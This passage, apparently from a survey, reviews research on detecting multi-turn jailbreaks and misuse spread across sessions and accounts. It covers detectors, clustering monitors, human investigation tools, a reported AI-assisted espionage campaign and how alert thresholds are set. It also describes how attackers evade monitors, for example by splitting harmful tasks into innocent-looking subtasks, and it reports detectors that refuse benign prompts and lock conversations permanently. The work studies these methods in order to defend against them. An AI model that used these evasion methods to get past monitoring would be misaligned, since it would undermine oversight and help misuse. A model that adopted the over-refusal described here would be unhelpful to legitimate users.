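The method scores each turn using a list of suspicious phrases, so it needs no language model. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.2% on 10,066 benign conversations, nearly all of them real ChatGPT conversations. Software assembled most of the attacks from sentences in published jailbreaks, which suits a phrase list. The formula caught no attacks in two other collections, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. Their messages contained none of the listed phrases, so every turn scored zero and the total stayed at zero regardless of the conversation's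 length.

### A learned memory

DeepContext replaces the running total with a memory that the detector learns to update. A fine-tuned BERT encoder converts each user message into a vector *e*(*t*), giving more weight to words that matter for detecting attacks. A recurrent network then combines this vector with its state from the previous turn, a list of 2,048 numbers:

*h*(*t*) = (1 − *z*(*t*)) ⊙ *h*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) ⊙ *h̃*(*t*).

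Here *h̃*(*t*) is a proposed new state, ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and *z*(*t*) holds values between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each entry in the old state to replace. The network learns from examples which details to keep. A final classifier takes both the state and the current message as input, so it can flag an openly harmful message even if the earlier turns weren't suspicious. Since the state stays the same size, processing the fortieth turn takes about as much computation as processing the second.

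Albrethsen and colleagues trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. Their test set had 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations. They report precision but not false-positive rates, so the rates below are calculated from precision, recall and the sizes of the two groups.

| Detector | Attacks caught | FPR (calculated) | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | about 3.5% | 19 ms |
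| Prompt Guard 2 | 60% | about 5.0% | 4 ms |
| GPT-5 nano as judge | 55% | about 3.4% | 317 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42% | about 5.9% | 43 ms |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | about 1.8% | 77 ms |

DeepContext and GPT-5 nano had nearly the same false-positive rate, so a lower threshold alone doesn't explain the 28-point gap in the share of attacks they caught. However, DeepContext had trained on other conversations from several of the test's sources. Half of the attacks had at least seven turns, while half of the benign conversations had four or fewer, so length alone could have helped a trained detector. The false alarms included complex function-calling requests, which is a concern for anyone screening a programming agent.

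### Reading turns first, then the conversation

Hu and colleagues' detector keeps more of the text. An encoder with 278 million parameters processes each turn separately, including the main model's replies, and produces a summary vector for the turn and a vector for each token. A second network with four layers compares the summaries to find patterns across turns and can also use the vectors for individual tokens in any turn. It outputs one probability for the whole conversation.

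The training set contained 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. The benign conversations included hard cases structured like attacks, with long exchanges and increasingly complex questions. The test set had 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them jailbreaks.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Precision | FPR | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 88.5% | 3.4% | 0.5136 |
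| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 91.7% | 4.3% | 0.7682 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 5.8% | 0.8691 |
| Hierarchical detector | 92.1% | 95.9% | 2.8% | 0.9394 |

The reported F1 lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is 0.07, with about half as many false positives. However, Opus's recall and precision give an F1 of 0.84, so the lead should probably be 0.10.

Replacing the second network with a plain average of the turn vectors cut the share of jailbreaks caught to 75.6% and raised the false-positive rate to 4.6%. Even with a good encoder, averaging hides a few revealing turns among many ordinary ones. A version that compared only the summaries, without the tokens, still caught 90.8% but had a false-positive rate of 5.1%. Seeing the exact wording seems to help mainly in clearing innocent conversations that are structured like attacks.

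The comparison with Claude gives the trained detector an advantage. Hu and colleagues removed duplicates between the training and test sets, but both sets drew on several of the same collections of benign chats and included the same types of synthetic attack. The detector could therefore learn how jailbreaks are labelled in these datasets, while Claude had to infer this from a prompt. The detector also keeps only the most recent 24 turns and the first 256 tokens of each, so it would miss the start of a very long conversation and most of a long pasted document.

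### Three judgements without training

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, prompt an existing language model for three judgements, so their method needs no training data. The first rates the current request from 1 to 5. The second decides whether the conversation so far shows harmful intent. The third decides whether the previous reply could help someone cause harm. The software combines them as

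*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × √(α*H*² + β*P*²),

where *R* is the rating of the current request, and *H* and *P* are the verdicts on the history and the previous reply. Each verdict is zero if the model found no problem and a fixed positive number otherwise. The history counts fully when the current request looks harmless (*R* = 1) and not at all when the request already has the highest rating. If *F* fails to fall for three turns running, the software adds a penalty. Scores up to 2.0 get a normal answer, scores up to 3.5 get a cautious one, and anything higher gets a refusal. After one refusal, the software refuses every later message in the conversation.

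Ma and colleagues tested THRD with two automated attackers and two small open models. It reduced the attacks' success rate from between 73% and 100% to between 0.2% and 4.0%. THRD stopped only 18% of one attacker's conversations with the first model at the first turn, and 29% with the second, so most detections depended on later turns. The order of the turns mattered less than their content. Shuffling the history raised the attacks' success rate only from about 0.7% to 1.3% with one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% with the other.

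There is much less evidence on false positives. On a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, the models refused 12.4% and 18.8% with THRD, compared with 9.6% and 16.0% without it. Many of the mistakes came from single words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. The test used single prompts, so it doesn't measure how often THRD interrupts a benign conversation. That rate matters more because refusal is permanent. If THRD wrongly refused 0.5% of ordinary messages, and these errors were independent, it would lock about 10% of benign conversations by the twentieth turn. Permanent refusal does provide some protection, since removing it raised one attack's success rate from 1.6% to 5.2%.

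The other obstacle is that the three judgements added 15 to 22 seconds per turn on a single consumer graphics card, mostly because one of them requires rereading the conversation history.

### Finding the turn that completes the harm

A user who intends to misuse chemistry may begin with the same questions as a student. Refusing at the first question penalises the student, but waiting until the conversation is obviously harmful may mean the user already has what they wanted. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define the right moment to intervene as the first turn at which the main model's next reply would complete the harm:

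*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1}.

Here *x*ₜ is the conversation up to turn *t*, including any reply that the model has drafted but the user hasn't received. Suff equals 1 when *x*ₜ is enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal *g*. So *t*\* depends on the model's replies as well as the user's questions, and the same questions may never reach it if the model gives only general answers.

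Their detector, TurnGate, reads each drafted reply in context and passes or blocks it. Shen and colleagues trained it on MTID, a dataset they built of 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful goal until an evaluator judged the information sufficient, and that point was marked as *t*\*. The same software then held benign conversations with similar technical vocabulary but safe goals. This matching makes it hard for the detector to succeed by treating all chemistry as suspicious.

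TurnGate starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It is trained first on labelled turns and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for passing safe replies and for blocking at exactly *t*\*. It is penalised for blocking a benign conversation, missing *t*\*, or blocking an attack too early. In one version, the penalty for blocking early is proportional to 1 − *t*/*t*\*, so a block at turn three when *t*\* is six receives half the maximum early penalty.

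The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations whose goals were not in its training data.

| Monitor | Benign conversations passed | Attacks blocked at *t*\* | Blocked too early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2, full conversation | 82.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% |
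| Qwen3-4B trained on whole-conversation labels | 60.9% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate | 83.4% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% |

Llama Guard received the history and the drafted reply but missed almost every attack, because each piece of information was acceptable by the model's standards. TurnGate stopped 82% of attacks in time, though about half of those stops came earlier than necessary, and it interrupted 16.6% of benign conversations. Reinforcement learning cut TurnGate's miss rate from 37.9% to 17.7%, but about two-thirds of that improvement came from blocking more attacks too early.

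Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the replies. The definition of *t*\* supports this, but the GPT-5.2 results are less clear. The version that received the replies missed far more attacks than the version that didn't, though it also interrupted fewer benign conversations. The two versions also had different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the replies, but it does suggest that reading them helps little unless the monitor has learned what to look for. If the monitor reads the finished draft, the user also can't see the reply while the model is writing it.

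TurnGate performed worse outside its training conditions. When Shen and colleagues trained it on chemistry and tested it on cybersecurity, it missed 50% of attacks, compared with 21% when they trained it on cybersecurity. When they trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41%, compared with 12% when they trained it on chemistry. Against an automated attacker that adapted to each block, 26% of attacks succeeded after one round of attempts and nearly 68% after five. The other monitors in that test did worse.

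### Finished conversations and live decisions

These detectors have different goals, so their scores aren't interchangeable. Hu and colleagues classify finished conversations. Their second network compares every turn with every other turn, including later ones, and the reported scores don't show how early it could have flagged a conversation. Such a detector is well suited to searching past conversations. An operator who wants to stop a conversation in progress would need to test it on partial transcripts.

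A detector trained on whole-conversation labels can perform poorly when it has to act live. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, such a detector missed only 9% of attacks, but it blocked most attacks too early and interrupted 39% of benign conversations. This is probably because the opening turns of an attack are labeled "attack" even though they look just like the opening turns of a benign conversation.

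SafeDream aims to raise an alarm before the main model's first harmful reply. Yan and colleagues measure how many turns before that reply the alarm comes, and SafeDream averages 1.1 turns on the main test set. An earlier alarm always scores better on this measure, but Shen and colleagues would count a very early alarm as a mistake, because nothing harmful was about to happen. The early-warning measure makes sense if an alarm leads only to closer monitoring, but the exact turn matters more if an alarm ends the conversation.

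The average number of turns before detection can also mislead, because a detector can lower its average by missing attacks that develop slowly. DeepContext took 4.2 turns on average, and Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, took 3.1. But Qwen3Guard caught only 36% of the attacks, and Albrethsen and colleagues suspect that the ones it caught were mostly obvious.

### From test dialogues to real traffic

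A test set can contain clues that real traffic lacks. In CoSafe, a collection of multi-turn attacks, Mishra and colleagues found that every conversation labelled as gradual escalation had three user turns and every one in the comparison group had one, so a detector could get a perfect score by counting turns. They built a new benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and each attack is paired with a benign conversation on the same topic.

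High scores on synthetic conversations didn't always carry over to conversations written by people. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of nearly 1.0 on the synthetic conversations but only 0.695 on the human-written ones. On the same human-written conversations, Qwen3Guard still scored 0.997, and a small recurrent detector that Mishra and colleagues had trained only on synthetic data scored 0.919. However, the human-written attacks and benign chats came from different collections, so a detector could have told them apart by topic. When Mishra and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training data, their detector's average AUROC on that type was about 0.65, not far above chance.

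Many of the attacks in these studies come from software that follows a few known strategies, while human attackers are less uniform. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) cites 537 human-written jailbreak conversations whose writers exploited the coherence of a dialogue in ways that automated single-turn attacks don't reproduce. Albrethsen and colleagues included 35 of these conversations in their test, a small part of the evidence for DeepContext.

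Benign conversations also drift. Someone who reads about a cyberattack may ask what ransomware is, then how it spreads, then why an antivirus program missed it. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which a user begins with general remarks about cybersecurity and moves on to malware that evades traditional detection. The monitor labels the second turn "caution" because a helpful answer could still stay general. The user in this example was an automated attacker, but an interested student could have written both messages. Mishra and colleagues measured drift with a simple score that combined change of topic, accumulated disclosures and weakening refusals, but its AUROC on their five types of attack was 0.52, almost the same as guessing.

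The choice of benign conversations probably explains much of the gap between Hu and colleagues' 2.8% false-positive rate and TurnGate's 16.6%. Most of Hu and colleagues' benign examples were ordinary chats, while all of TurnGate's were technical conversations built to resemble attacks. The rate may be closer to 2.8% for a general-purpose chatbot and closer to 16.6% for a chemistry assistant. Corll's 1.2% comes mainly from real conversations, but only those in which every turn was labeled non-toxic, which probably excluded some difficult ones.

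Attacks are also much rarer in real use than in test sets. Jailbreaks made up 42% of Hu and colleagues' test set, where 96% of the detector's flags were correct. If only 100 of 100,000 real conversations were attacks and the error rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 92 of them but also flag about 2,800 benign conversations, so only 3% of its flags would be correct. An operator could add a second detector, such as one that classifies each message together with its reply, but would first need to know how often both detectors make the same mistake.

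All of these detectors start from nothing in each new chat, so they can't connect requests that someone spreads over several sessions or accounts, even with a longer memory within each chat.

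## Connecting requests spread over sessions and accounts

When someone fakes an invoice over several chats, as in the opening example, a detector that looks for drift within a chat misses it because each chat contains a complete, ordinary office task. To catch the fraud, software has to store earlier requests, work out which ones belong together, and show them together to a model or a person. This is fairly easy when all the requests arrive in one session, harder when they are scattered through an account's history, and hardest when one person uses several accounts.

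### Rereading a growing list of subtasks

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested the one-session case with 50 harmful agent tasks, including fraud and harassment, each divided into harmless-looking subtasks. Dividing the tasks cut GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. The researchers then used ordinary language models to detect harmful intent from the subtasks, with up to 86% accuracy. Accuracy dropped drastically when they mixed in unrelated harmless subtasks. Using a more capable model or combining several models didn't reliably help.

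*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, a larger study at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into subtasks. The monitor is a small language model with a carefully written prompt. After each new subtask, it reads all the subtasks so far and decides whether together they point to a harmful goal. It stopped 93% of the attacks, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. It also remained effective when the researchers added large numbers of random tasks and attacked it with automated tools.

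The two studies' findings on unrelated tasks conflict, probably because their prompts differed. The workshop paper used only basic prompt engineering, while the later monitor had a prompt written for this job. The 86% and 93% figures come from different tasks and metrics, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

The 93% also depends on a generous timing rule. DecomposedHarm accepts any flag at or before the subtask that makes the harm achievable, so a monitor can flag the first subtask and still get full credit. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) applied a stricter rule in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They had a model play out 1,165 of the dataset's agent tasks, half of them harmful, as full transcripts with simulated tools. A flag counted as well timed only if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the step that achieved the goal. The table shows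 results for one open model, Gemma 4 26B, with at most 10% of benign transcripts flagged.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Attacks flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole transcript, for the combined intent of the tasks | 96% | 17% |
| The whole transcript, for the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that a first call picks out of the transcript | 93% | 50% |

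Reading the history raised the share of attacks flagged from 78% to 96%, which supports the main claim of the ICLR study. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The monitor that scored 17% did better than that figure suggests, because it often flagged the user's message just before the window opened. The other timing figures are somewhat inflated because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing the thresholds on separate data lowered the figures by about 12 points on average.

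When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts with most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives, which is right if a flag interrupts the agent. But if flags are kept in an account record, a refused request is still evidence about the user.

The monitor's prompt also affects how well it detects attacks other than divided tasks. On prompt injections, the monitor prompted to look for combined intent did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52, while the one prompted to judge the agent's current action reached 0.985.

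### What to keep about each user

A monitor that rereads the full history at every new request has much more to read as the history grows. The harmful agent tasks in DecomposedHarm have a median of seven subtasks, and for a task of that length the monitor would read 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28 subtasks in total, counting repeats. For an account with 400 requests, the total would be 80,200. A provider that wants to follow users across sessions therefore has to decide what to keep from earlier requests.

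Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test of how well defenses connect such requests, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. It uses hard questions about biology and cybersecurity that models with strong safeguards refuse and weak models get wrong. Questions that weak models could answer were excluded because blocking a request achieves little if the user can get the answer from a weak model with no safeguards. About 1% of 4,800 candidate questions passed the filters, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. The harmless requests came from questions that leading models answer in the same fields, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising the subject.

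Llama Guard 3, reading one request at a time, could barely distinguish pieces of harmful questions from pieces of harmless ones (AUROC 0.60). Training it on examples of the same attack raised the AUROC to 0.76. The stateful defence uses the trained version only to score each request. It keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from each user's history of up to 400 and discards the rest. When a new request arrives, a second model reads these requests, most suspicious first, and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the defence blocks the user's later requests.

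With Llama 3 70B as the second model, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the trained Llama Guard it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the list of suspicious requests seems to help mainly when the model reading it is good at inferring things from context. Brown and colleagues also tried keeping the most recent requests instead of the most suspicious ones, but this failed when harmless requests crowded out the relevant ones. The list worked better, but its precision also fell as the harmful share of the history shrank.

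An AUROC of 0.86 is still far too low to justify banning people automatically. Among 1,000 users, one of them harmful, about 140 benign users would on average rank above the harmful one.

A list of suspicious requests also has a gap, because a piece that looks completely innocent never gets onto it. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, keep a record of what the main model has produced for each user instead. Experts first write a list of the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the main model's outputs and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). The software combines these marks over all *n* sessions with a logical OR,

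*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

so a component stays marked once any session has produced it. The detector flags the user when *V* covers a set fraction of the components for any attack. A hypothetical list for invoice fraud would work like this.

| Session | Page layout | Payment clause | Reminder letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, first chat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Monday, second chat | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Monday, a soup recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
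| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Account total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, with the same language model as the judge in all three. Magnet's precision can be calculated from its reported recall and F1.

| Detector | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The user's 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | about 95% |

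Most of the gain came from looking across sessions, and the component list added only three points. The list's advantage is clearer when a history is very repetitive. In a separate test, heavy repetition cut the 20-message detector's recall from 59% to 43% and Magnet's from 73% to 66%.

A freelance designer who sends invoices would also match every component in the invoice table. An account's total never goes down, so an honest account matches more components the longer it exists. Experts can reduce this problem by listing more suspicious components, such as another company's letterhead, but they have to think of the attack in advance. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm, so it's hard to say how quickly ordinary accounts would fill a list that covered dozens.

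### Linking accounts by what they ask

Both of these defences need to know which requests came from the same user. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a standard monitor caught attacks spread over accounts only about a fifth as often as earlier agent attacks. They then linked requests by content instead of by user, since pieces of one project tend to resemble one another even when they come from different accounts.

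A standard monitor first scores each request from 0 to 1. The software then converts the request and its context into an embedding *e* and compares it with the centre *c*ⱼ of every existing cluster of earlier requests:

*j*\* = argmaxⱼ ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩.

A request joins the closest cluster if the two are similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one. Each cluster has a list of its most suspicious members. Comparing a request with a few cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation.

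A second judge reads related requests from different accounts together. The software calls it only when a new request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse, or when the request's cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from other sessions. These calls are rare, so the delay for about 99% of requests stayed close to that of the standard monitor.

In the main test, the researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in ordinary traffic from programming and web agents. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model.

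| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.7% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.5% |

The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. An attack counts as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have completed some parts of the attack by then.

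One of the larger simulations had 272 attack conversations and 27,200 benign ones, so even a 1.5% false-positive rate means about 400 wrongly refused conversations. A setting that caught 85% of attacks refused 4.3% of benign conversations, or nearly 1,200, while the standard monitor had to refuse 9% to catch as many. Real services presumably have far more than 100 benign conversations for every attack, and the advantage of clustering had already narrowed as the simulated ratio rose from 10 to 100.

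Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then spent two months attacking it. They found that related requests could be split between neighbouring clusters, which delayed review, and that ambiguous requests could linger in a cluster and cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to search several related clusters and show the judge only the most suspicious members. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to jailbreak a model reuse variants of the same attempt across sessions and accounts. Brown and colleagues still expect that someone who works hard enough at disguising the pieces can get some of them through.

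### Summaries, clusters and human investigators

A live monitor has to decide while the user waits. Review after the fact can take hours and cover much more material, and Anthropic has described two tools for it.

*Clio* (2024) gives a broad view of many users. Language models summarise each conversation, and the software turns one aspect of it, such as the topic, into an embedding. The k-means algorithm groups similar conversations, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can explore from broad categories to specific ones. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Clio drops small clusters, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations, to protect privacy. That suits research on how people use the model, but investigators who kept the same limit might miss a fraud ring with a dozen accounts.

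The other tool examines one user at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used it when Claude first gained the ability to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website could come from somebody testing the site or from a click farm, which generates fake clicks to defraud advertisers. A single click looks the same in both cases, so only the pattern of use can distinguish them.

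A language model first compresses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single prompt, from which the model writes a report on the user's overall activity, rates the possible harm and cites supporting interactions. A human reviewer reads the report and, if it looks worrying, checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others, in case the cited ones are unrepresentative.

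Staff who compared summaries with the originals judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. At that rate, a report on 200 interactions would include about eight summaries too inaccurate to assess harm, so it matters that the reviewer goes back to the originals. Sumers and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the user-level ratings but didn't publish them. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions hadn't listed them. A component list like Magnet's would have missed these attempts unless an expert had thought to include them.

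Anthropic's investigators used both tools in the cases reported in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), to look for harm that the standard detectors had missed. Leads also come from enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. The investigators then work out what happened and, where they can, who did it, and ban the accounts involved.

Linking accounts can take judgement as well as software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several groups of suspected data thieves with different tools and habits. Investigators concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation. According to the report, the thieves also used a victim's stolen API key, which gives software access to a model, to attack other organisations for about three weeks. A per-user history would have mixed their requests with those of a legitimate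 customer.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's software gave Claude separate technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and the operators said they worked for security firms. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

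Anthropic says the activity eventually triggered detection because it was sustained, but doesn't say which detector fired. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. Counting requests would be enough to tell that no human was typing them, but many legitimate agents also work at that speed.

During the ten-day investigation, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping an early-warning system and developing new ways to investigate attacks spread over many sessions, so it didn't yet have a mature live system for this. The report doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't tell how long it ran unnoticed. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated,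 including lone individuals.

### Stored data, mistaken links and delay

A provider can't do any of this review if it deletes each conversation as soon as the model has answered, as many business customers had negotiated. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required 30 days of retention for all traffic, even from those customers. Anthropic doesn't train on the data and logs any human access. The 30-day period also limits how far back an investigator can look. A provider could keep a compact record like Magnet's for longer at little cost, but that would in effect be a record of suspicions about a named customer.

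Anthropic and OpenAI are both now trying to detect misuse without holding the data. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Covered Models* says will roll out in phases from autumn 2026, lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Alerts go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, so the customer has to provide staff to review them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. This works well against a stolen key or a rogue employee, but badly if the customer is the attacker. It may also make requests spread over two customers harder to connect. OpenAI is testing a system that looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*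 (2026).

Summaries reduce how much a reviewer has to read, but they don't make the data anonymous. Anthropic applies the same access rules to summaries of individual users as to the original conversations. Clio's summaries are meant to be safer because the software removes personal details and a model checks the result, but *CLIOPATRA* studies how an attacker could extract private information from them.

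Linking accounts by the similarity of their requests can also group unrelated people who merely have something in common. Suppose a clustering monitor sends a cluster to a second judge when it contains five requests that each score above 0.4 and together exceed 2.5. Thirty chemistry students work on the same assignment, and each student's question scores 0.55. No single question comes close to being refused, but the top five add up to 2.75, so the judge receives similar suspicious questions from five different accounts, just as it would in a real attack. Removing duplicates doesn't help if the students use their own words.

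Links based on identity have the same weakness. Isak and Dressman suggest using payment details, device fingerprints and network addresses to connect accounts that one person controls. But a company card or an office network also connects hundreds of colleagues, and a hospital whose staff share one API key looks like a single user whose requests cover a suspiciously wide range of topics.

Delay is the hardest drawback to reduce. In the espionage case, the provider banned the accounts after some intrusions had succeeded, and a ban doesn't recover stolen data. It can still protect later targets and help the provider learn what to look for. A live clustering monitor can act sooner, but in the simulations with heavier background traffic, it had to refuse between 1.5% and 4.3% of benign conversations. An investigator who takes ten days has time to read the conversations before banning anyone.

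## Combining detectors and setting the threshold

At a false-positive rate of 1.5%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly refuse 15,000 of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many attacks the refusals stop, and attacks are rare in most services.

### Rare attacks and long sessions

Suppose an agent platform screens 1,000,000 tool results, of which 100 carry an injection, and its detector catches 90 of those. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags about 10,000 harmless results, so its precision is only 0.9%. With a rate of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless results, and precision rises to 15%. The general formula is

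precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. Better recall hardly helps here. A detector that caught all 100 injections at a false-positive rate of 1% would still have a precision of only 1%. For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about *rb*, or 0.009%.

A detector that scores well on a benchmark can still raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a DeBERTa classifier that reached an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data. They calculated that 89% of its flags would be right if one input in ten were an attack, but only 7% if one in a thousand were.

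Operators rarely know the base rate of attacks in their own traffic. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, assume that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack. They say this is close to an estimate for résumés but higher than estimates for web pages. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large transfers, where attacks may be more common and an interruption is easier to justify.

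False alarms also add up over a session, as they do over the segments of a long document. With independent errors, the chance of at least one in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

Anthropic reports a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action for auto mode. If errors are independent, a session of 100 screened actions then has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. At 0.05% per action the chance is about 5%, and keeping it to 1% would require a rate of 0.01%. Real errors probably cluster, because a user with an unusual project may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Fewer sessions would then be interrupted than these figures suggest, but some of those would be close to unusable. An operator can measure the share of interrupted sessions directly, as Liu did by recording the share of harmless tasks in which a detector flagged at least one tool result.

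### Cheap checks before costly ones

Suppose two detectors each have a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20%, with independent errors. If the software acts only when both flag an item, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01% but the miss rate rises to 36%. If it acts when either one does, the miss rate falls to 4% and the false-positive rate rises to about 2%. Real detectors share some of their mistakes, which reduces the benefit of either rule.

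A cascade usually works like the rule that both must agree, except that the costlier detector runs only on what the cheaper one has flagged. The average cost per item is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of items that the first stage escalates. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cascade that Anthropic built against jailbreaks. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If *c*₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the share in the paper. (The paper's overall cost figures imply a total nearer 0.56, so the one-third and the 10% are probably rounded.)

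With these numbers, halving the share of escalated traffic would save only about 12%. A cheaper first stage would save far more.

The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so the first stage needs a low threshold. Anthropic set its first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It could accept many false alarms because a flag only sends the exchange to a better classifier. The second stage can still clear a real attack by mistake, as the slower check in auto mode sometimes does.

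### Reading the reply in context

Anthropic's cascade builds on *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced detectors trained on synthetic examples. Language models wrote the examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the main model may help with. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They allowed help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making certain banned chemicals. One detector read the user's prompt and another read the reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the detectors cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%.

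Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attacks spread a harmful request over parts of the prompt that each looked harmless. Others got the main model to write replies whose meaning was unclear without the prompt, which the output classifier never received. Both kinds of attack tended to make the main model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with another. Because the loss varied, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's capability less.

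An exchange classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation, replaced the separate input and output classifiers. It first scores the prompt alone. As the main model writes its reply, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, reusing stored computations so that it doesn't have to reread the whole conversation each time. It still used 50% more compute than the two classifiers it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

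To compare the systems, Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack them. Each had to find one strategy that drew detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An answer counted if it covered at least half as much of a grading checklist as an unprotected model's answer did. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier.

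### A probe inside the main model

To make the first stage cheaper, Anthropic replaced it with a linear probe. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them at each token:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *k*.

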